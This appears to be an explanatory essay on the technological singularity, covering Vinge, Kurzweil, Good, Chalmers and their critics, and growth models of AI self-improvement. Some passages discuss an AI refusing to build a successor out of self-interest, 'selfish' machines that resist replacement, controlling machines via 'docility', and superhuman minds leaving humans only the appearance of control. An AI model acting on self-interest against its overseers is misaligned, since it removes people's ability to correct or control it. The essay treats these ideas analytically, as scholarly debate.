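# The technological singularity and the place of humans in it

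## What "singularity" and "partner" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point past which people could no longer predict or control machine-driven progress. In the usual story, people build machines that can design better machines, the better machines do that work faster, and the world soon changes more than any forecaster could have foreseen. Nobody has observed such a point. Writers disagree about what it would consist of, when it would come and, most of all, what part humans would play. Some expect humans and machines to go through it together, while others expect humans to have little part in it.

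### Where the word comes from

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function is undefined or breaks down. For example, 1/x grows past every finite number as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. The word has been applied to human history since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the computing pioneer. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

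That is only one sentence, in a passage about how human interests might change, and it mentions no date or thinking machines. It is also Ulam's paraphrase, so nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word. In strict mathematical use, an essential singularity is worse behaved than the 1/x kind. Near it, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, so its values don't show where it is heading. If Ulam meant that, his image was about unpredictability more than speed. Later readers took it to be more about speed. One of them, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and finds in it the idea that progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period, though Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating".

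Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the idea in print. He made the argument more fully ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and described four ways this might happen: a computer that is superhumanly intelligent by itself, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, or a biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary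 progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb.

Kurzweil's version is broader and its date is later. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his questions and answers on the book, he set the date at 2045, when newly made machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005. He also expected that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) kept to 2029 for the Turing test and "around 2045" for the singularity. By then he used the word to mean a merger, in which people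 would extend their brains with layers of artificial neurons running on remote computers. Nautilus' review, *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), points out that many futurists instead mean the moment when AI can copy and improve itself without guidance.

The research group AI Impacts, in its commentary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045, when he expects machines to be a billion times more powerful than humanity, given that the changes he forecast for the early 2030s would already be profound and disruptive. The objection is fair, because no year stands out on a smooth exponential curve and the date depends on which threshold the forecaster picks.

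### Three claims under one name

Kurzweil's central claim is steady acceleration. He argues that information technology keeps improving by a roughly constant factor because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that "singularity" is a metaphor. Steady acceleration is the most measurable of the claims, and its record is decent. Kurzweil calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. Growth stayed exponential but was slower than he had expected. In 2005 he gave a doubling time of about a year, which would have produced an increase of some 260,000 times over eighteen years.

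Cheaper computing also doesn't make other technologies advance at the same pace. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that table-top devices would be able to make almost any product out of cheap raw materials, molecule by molecule, in the 2020s. According to Nautilus, his new book moves this to the 2030s. The reviewer complains that Kurzweil treats technical progress as a straight road when its history is full of detours and dead ends. That criticism applies more strongly to forecasts like this one than to forecasts about the price of computation.

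Vinge claims that people cannot predict what lies beyond the singularity, the point where "our models must be discarded". He argues by analogy that people can no more foresee what the minds after them will do than other animals could have forecast a city. He distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which is human-like but much faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in kind. A dog's mind run at high speed, he suggests, might never reach a single human insight. His argument relies on strongly superhuman minds, since a fast human-like mind would at least want and fear things that people recognise.

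Kurzweil disagrees that a singularity blocks prediction so completely. He argues that people can reason about what follows it, just as physicists reason about the inside of black holes without visiting one. Vinge himself goes on to describe minds that copy, merge and change size. His claim seems best read as one of degree, with detailed forecasts failing and a few broad ones holding up. Prediction is also different from control, although this literature often discusses them together. An investor can dismiss a fund manager whose trades she could never have predicted, and astronomers predict eclipses that they cannot stop.

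The third claim is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Vinge quotes him, including his view that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Some economists reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the growth equation continued to hold. "Singular growth" is a clearer name for that much stronger condition, since AI could make ten years of progress in one without any quantity heading for infinity.

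Each of these can be true without the others. For decades, computing became cheaper at a fairly regular rate while people, with the help of design software, planned every generation of chips. This was acceleration without an explosion or a wall, and the curve was reliable enough for companies to budget by, which is if anything evidence against a wall. Suppose instead that biologists raised human intelligence, the last of Vinge's four routes, slowly over several generations. The descendants might be as opaque to us as he expects, even though no machine had ever improved a machine and nothing had sped up. Or suppose that AI systems took over AI research, made ten years' progress in six months and then ran short of chips for further experiments. This would be an intelligence explosion, but it could follow a long plateau, and people might foresee its effects tolerably well if it produced only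 cheap, competent office workers.

So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the next. In his essay, for example, Vinge expected that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar was still rising in 2023. That removes one reason to doubt Vinge's forecast, but it does not show that AI can take over its own development or that people could not foresee the results.

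### How AI research works

The claim about an intelligence explosion concerns the work of developing AI models. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training rather than written by hand. To train a language model, software feeds in a stretch of text, has the model guess what comes next, measures how far off the guess was and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Later stages give the model tasks, such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and reinforce whatever led to success. All of this uses compute, the hardware and running time needed to train, test and run AI systems.

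Researchers look for better ways to train models. One might suspect, for example, that a model would learn more from the same text if the easy passages came first. She writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in the order of the text, and compares them. Many ideas fail at this stage. If hers works, she tries it on larger models, because a gain at small scale can disappear at a larger one. If the gain holds, the idea goes into a full training run, which may occupy a great many chips for weeks or months. Much of the time between idea and finished model is therefore spent waiting for machines to compute, and an AI system that wrote the code instantly would not shorten that wait.

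When an idea like hers works, it raises algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. If last year's method needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and this year's needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Software improvements alone can therefore drive AI progress for a while, even if nobody builds another chip factory.

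Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The "self" is a little misleading, because a model typically writes code or runs experiments that are used to build a successor rather than reworking itself. The degree of automation can range from a programming assistant that saves a researcher an hour a day to a system that picks the ideas, tests them and trains the next model with no person involved.

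A loop of self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion only if it accelerates. Kurzweil assumes that it does when he describes machines that have access to their own design and improve it in an ever quicker cycle. But each generation might help only a little while the remaining improvements become harder to find, and then the loop would run without accelerating. If it did accelerate for long enough, the expected result is superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field.

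### Who counts as a partner

Partnership between people and machines can mean quite different relations. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reassures people who fear being left behind that AI will not be a competitor, because it "will become an extension of ourselves". Vinge was less comfortable, and thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Yet he also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and decision software to take guidance from its user as well as give it.

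A contributor adds to the result, meaning that it would be worse, later or more expensive without her if the machines and everyone else stayed in place. A decision-maker has authority over the result and can change or stop the work, even against the machines' advice. A person physically joined to a machine, for instance through a brain implant, does some of her thinking with it, which is the relation Kurzweil has in mind. A beneficiary gains from the result. Payment is separate from all of these roles, since people can contribute without being paid or receive money without contributing.

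A patient cured by a machine-designed drug is a beneficiary, however much she gains, because the drug would exist without her. If she had volunteered for the clinical trial, she would also have been a contributor, because a trial needs volunteers to produce a result. She can refuse the treatment, so she has authority over her own body, but she has none over what the laboratory does next. A brain implant would not change this by itself. Vinge thought that even a slow link into the brain, at 100 bits per second, would be of great use to people disabled by a stroke. A patient with such a link would be physically joined to a machine, but she might still add nothing to any discovery and decide nothing beyond her own affairs.

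The shareholder in an AI company is a more awkward case. She contributed capital if she bought new shares from the company, because her money helped to pay for chips, but the company received nothing if she bought them from another investor. Her votes give her formal authority, which amounts to almost nothing for a small holder and to control for a founder with most of the votes. Neither has to understand how a model works. Holding authority without taking part in the work is ordinary, and most large companies operate that way.

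A junior researcher at the same company is usually in the opposite position. She contributes, because the next model would be somewhat worse without her experiments, but she does not choose what the company trains or whether it releases the model. If an AI system came to run the same experiments equally well and at no greater cost, the model would be no worse without her. She would then no longer be a contributor, even if she kept her job and her name on the papers.

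Someone who only benefits is not a partner. In business, partners contribute work or money, or take part in decisions, and they normally share the risk. A dog benefits from its owner's promotion without being a partner in the firm. If benefit were enough, every future in which people lived well would count as a partnership, even one in which no human did or decided anything. Those who expect people to share in the achievement would then have nothing to dispute with those who expect them only to watch it.

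In Vinge's most hopeful scenario, such people are the "stay-behinds", humans who remain unaltered while others become something greater. He hopes they will be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters". They would have nothing the greater minds needed and no power to overrule them, so their comfort would last only as long as those minds' goodwill. Someone who cares only about how well people live might reasonably accept that, but the stay-behinds would be well-kept dependants, even if the machines let them believe otherwise.

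## The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about how brains and machines might represent meaning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
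2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. (Good leaves this step to the reader.)
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

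Quotations of Good often omit this proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose *The Singularity* (2010) gives a more careful version of the argument, ends his quotation just before it. Without the proviso, Good's claim is that people could build one machine and then stop inventing. The proviso adds that they must keep the machine under control, and Good expects them to learn how from the machine itself. This is odd, because people could rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if it were already docile, so somebody would first have to make it docile by other means.

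Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not think people could avoid the problem by refusing to build it. In a 1959 report, quoted on Stafforini's website, he had written that handing every scientific problem to machines might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

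Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched how an intelligence explosion might happen. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were superb at retrieving information but uninspired at most other things, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. The argument needs stronger support than this estimate, because an explosion requires the improvement to repeat many times.

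### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers wanted critics to have to name the step they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

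1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. He also attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

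Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his paper. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and only those planets would have anyone on them to ask how easily it evolves. Its appearance on Earth would then be little evidence of how hard it is to produce.

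The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Machine learning does seem extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, as they already do with language models. A critic who rejects this step would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie near the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached such a limit, and this is probably the best supported part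 of his argument.

The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a much stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that it can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than the best people could design. The best people could design was the first machine, so its successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so the gains compound, and after 49 generations the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started.

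The calculation doesn't specify how long 49 generations take. At one per decade, they would take nearly five centuries, which is too slow to be an explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes a similar point about a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner never becomes suddenly rich. Chalmers gets the speed by separately assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

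### Whether intelligence is one quantity

"Ten per cent more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single general intelligence. It is much less clear that the same pattern holds for machines, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be unable to hold a conversation.

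Even if everybody agreed on which abilities to count, they would still have to choose a scale. If four successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on one scale, they score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale that counts the zeros. The same machines show an explosion on the first scale and steady progress on the second. Chalmers concedes this and asks only for a scale that fits people's intuitive judgements of intelligence, but that requirement doesn't narrow the choice very much.

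The problem also affects the critics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, one of the most detailed attacks on the idea, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a survey of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with hardware. Chess ratings, however, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether progress in chess was slow or fast therefore depends on whether one measures it by ratings or by odds.

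Chalmers has a better answer that does without general intelligence. The argument needs only some ability, G, for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have G. His example is programming ability. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with G. He finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, although systems that were good at design might still build happy ones.

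This strengthens the argument considerably, because a machine would only have to be good at AI research to start the process. But it also means the explosion could be narrow. Machines might become extremely good at building machines that can build further machines, yet be of little help in curing cancer or negotiating peace treaties. Chalmers considers it an open question how far the abilities people care about would increase together.

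### Whether more intelligent machines are better designers

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so a machine that was brilliant at everything else would not qualify. The definition doesn't make an ultraintelligent machine any easier to build, though. A system might outdo every mathematician and still have poor judgement about which experiments are worth weeks of computing time.

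Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If the comparison concerns design ability, the computer is evidence that the difference was large. It is also unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, which a self-improving process requires. Thorstad seems right on each point, and the example gives the proportionality thesis very little support.

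Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument that came from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though nobody expects one. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain can absorb only so much. AI designers could avoid the second difficulty by building a larger or better learner, which no teacher can do. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so Good's conclusion can't follow from the form alone and has to depend on facts about AI research.

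### Better every time, but never past a limit

Suppose that human designers score 10 on some agreed scale and build a machine that scores 11. That machine builds one that scores 11.5, which builds one that scores 11.75, and each later gain is half the one before. After n generations the total gain is 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is always less than 2, so no machine reaches 12 even if the improvements continue forever.

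The table compares this with two other patterns, one in which every gain is the same size and one in which the gains shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

| Generations | Equal gains | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.83 | 11.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.93 | 11.998 |
| 100 | 110 | 15.19 | just under 12 |

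In every column, each machine builds a better one. The middle column has no upper limit, so shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling, but getting from 10 to 20 takes 12,367 generations. Percentage gains can also behave like those in the last column. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Compounded forever, these gains total about 21 per cent.

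The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers's argument. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it beats its creator by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it moves the doubt to the premise that each generation will produce another. If the fixed amount is 1, the machine that scores 11.5 doesn't count as a new generation, so the sequence stops at 11 and the premise is false. Chalmers accepts that the real issue is the proportionality thesis, and says he was disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

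Faster generations don't remove the limit that halving gains impose. If the first generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. If each machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within that time. Chalmers says this would truly deserve the name "singularity", though he expects the laws of physics to prevent it. If the gains halved with each generation instead, intelligence would still not get past 12, even after infinitely many generations.

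### Whether the gains keep their size

Thorstad expects the gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 even though research productivity fell eighteen-fold, because the industry used far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that this difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would remain even if machines did the research, although machines might be better than people at keeping up with a large body of knowledge.

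The chip example also supports the other side. Research became far less productive, but the doublings continued because effort grew to match. Increasing human research effort requires hiring more people, whereas when AI systems do the research, each improvement adds to the effort because a better or cheaper system can do the work of more researchers. Gains can therefore stay the same size if effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to measure and which can't be determined from examples about ponds or superteachers.

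Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chalmers argues that even if algorithms stopped improving, faster and more numerous systems could produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But much of that project was building plants to separate uranium and reactors to make plutonium, and thinking a hundred million times faster would not have sped up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

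A tenfold limit would still permit three years of AI progress in under four months, which is enough for an intelligence explosion in the sense of years compressed into months. Thorstad disputes a larger claim, that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. One of his examples, population growth, illustrates the difference. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, but the forecast he cites still has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100, nearly seven times the figure for 1900.

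He also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that people should put little confidence in the singularity until somebody provides it. This objection is fair against the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold within eighteen months, but weaker against Chalmers, who concludes only that superintelligence will exist within centuries if nothing prevents it.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

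The AI researcher François Chollet objects to the idea that intelligence is something inside a brain or a program. In a summary from his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that most of that intelligence is stored in civilisation. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he adds that the human brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes that follow objects, and that it needs these assumptions to take control of the body. If he is right, a program that rewrote itself but left its surroundings unchanged would gain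 little intelligence.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a wider ability to solve problems using things like tools. Much of a surgeon's power over disease comes from techne. Alone in a forest, she could do little to treat appendicitis, however clever she was.

Chalmers had already answered a version of this objection from two earlier critics, Francis Heylighen, who stressed the importance of embodiment, and Chris Nunn, who stressed the importance of culture. Chalmers replied that if an AI needs a body and a culture, engineers can supply them by putting it in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems or by simulating its environment. The objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but the explosion might not be fast, because robots and laboratories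 take time to build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners an almost supernatural ability to shape their environment. Yudkowsky calls this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison is strong because a chimpanzee raised in a human home, with human teachers and tools, still does not learn algebra, which shows that some differences in brains matter enormously.

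Yudkowsky also observes that the civilisation of 2017 might look like magic to someone from 1517. This supports Chollet's argument more than Yudkowsky's, because people in 1517 had much the same brains as people have now, and the difference came from five centuries of accumulated tools, books and institutions.

The two positions are closer than they look. According to Thorstad, Chollet proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills across a range of tasks, given a system's prior knowledge and experience. One system can clearly be better at that than another. A language model also doesn't start with an empty environment, because it trains on a large part of what civilisation has written down. Thorstad doubts that absorbing even the whole Library of Congress would produce superintelligence, since humanity already has the library and it "has only taken us so far".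 But no single person has read it all, and a system that could might find connections between distant subjects. Reading still can't provide the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Chollet's objection therefore amounts to another bottleneck for AI research. Experiments and chips will limit progress before long unless the machines speed those up too.

### Deciding not to build the next machine

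Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation was more likely than any of these obstacles to prevent an explosion. People might not want AI+, or might use laws, money or armies to stop others from building it. An AI+ might also decline to design a successor, because its designers had made it that way or because it worked out that a successor would be against its interests.

Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. But a machine too selfish to design its replacement is hardly docile, and letting it grow would make the people who depend on its docility less safe.

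One possible reply is that a single AI+ that strongly wanted to create more intelligent successors would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that machine comes first, but any that came before it might be able to hold it back. People could in principle hold back the first one, but he doubts that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such research, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

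## When feedback produces runaway growth

If nobody stops machines from designing their successors, research effort grows while the work gets harder, and the pace of progress depends on the balance between the two. Charles Jones published an equation for this balance in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

### Jones's equation

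In Jones's model, the speed of technological progress is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring it by how quickly a model can be trained to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled roughly every nine months by this measure.

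The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But teams often try the same idea, and large groups spend time coordinating, so economists usually assume λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

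(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year as the technology improves. With β = 0.5, the growth rate of A has halved by the time A has quadrupled. Restoring it would require doubling L^0.75, which takes about 2.5 times as many researchers. In general, the growth rate holds steady when L^λ grows in proportion to A^β, which means A grows in proportion to L^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Here r is 1.5, so one per cent more research effort eventually yields 1.5 per cent more efficiency.

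High returns don't cause an explosion while people do the research. If the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, efficiency growth settles at 3 per cent a year. Jones suggested a feedback loop in which better technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population then produced more technology. But that loop is slow because children take decades to become researchers.

### Replacing the researchers

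Once AI systems do all the research, the loop is much faster, because the same chips can run two copies of a system that comes to need half the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as L = CA, where C is the compute available for research. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds chips, C is constant and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. In the example, a fourfold gain in efficiency provides four times the research labour, but only 2.5 times is needed to maintain the growth rate. If λ were 0.25 instead, maintaining the growth rate would take sixteen times the labour, so growth would slow sharply despite the fourfold gain.

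Papers define r differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines r as λ/β, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent of A, 1 + λ − β. In the example, the returns to research, λ/β, are 1.5, while Ord's r would be 1.25. Both values cross 1 when λ equals β.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, illustrates the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Doubling its efficiency takes two papers, and so two months, after which two copies of the researcher fit on the same hardware. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next needs only 3 papers and the one after it 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months,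 and at that rate even infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The threshold is reached when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce also doubles each time and the pace stays constant.

### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, every doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 75 months. The equation gives infinite efficiency at that point, so this is singular growth. With λ = 0.25 and the same β, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, so efficiency keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

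| Doubling | λ = 0.75 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.25 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.1 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| 5th | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9th | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First 40 together | 75 months | 40 years | about 5,400 years |

Forty doublings would be a trillionfold gain. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes efficiency would really become infinite, as it does at the end of the r = 1.5 column. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then. It could still be useful if it fitted for the first 57 months, during which efficiency would rise 256-fold.

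Returns below 1 rule out singular growth in this model, but not an intelligence explosion. Suppose human researchers have been doubling efficiency every 12 months, and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 10,000. With λ = 0.25, progress is at first ten times as fast, because 10,000^0.25 is 10, so the next doubling takes 1.2 months. Later doublings take longer, but the first year still brings six, which would have taken human researchers six years at their old pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore uses separate parameters for the initial speed-up and the returns to research.

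These calculations rely heavily on L = CA, which implies that one per cent more efficiency always provides one per cent more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues allow this link to be weaker or stronger. In their model, efficiency raises AI capabilities and capabilities help to find better algorithms, so the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of these two effects. If one per cent more efficiency provided only half a per cent more labour, the exponent in the worked example would drop from 1.25 to 0.875. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, even with λ/β still at 1.5.

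In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science, which would mean a λ above 1 in Jones's equation. He reasoned that human scientists can share what they know only through slow channels such as speech, whereas all the parts of one large machine have rapid access to each other. But a million copies of one model might all have the same idea, which would make duplication worse than it is among people, so the λ of human laboratories is an uncertain guide to the λ of machines.

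The model also leaves out gains in intelligence, since it counts copies of a researcher who never gets cleverer. Ord calls the growth it describes a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more than becoming cheaper to run.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

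The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how easily such equations produce infinities. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, both knowledge and speed reach infinity at a finite date, whether or not people work alongside them.

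He thought the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened it by making computing power proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential. But if the number of computers also rose in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rose as the square of knowledge, and the model again produced a singularity.

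Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined the cases between these. If growth is proportional to A raised to any power above 1, the equation has a singularity. With a starting value of 1, the singularity arrives after 1 unit of time if the exponent is 2 and after 100 units if it is 1.01. In an equation of Jones's form with fixed exponents, growth that is faster than exponential therefore always reaches infinity in a finite time.

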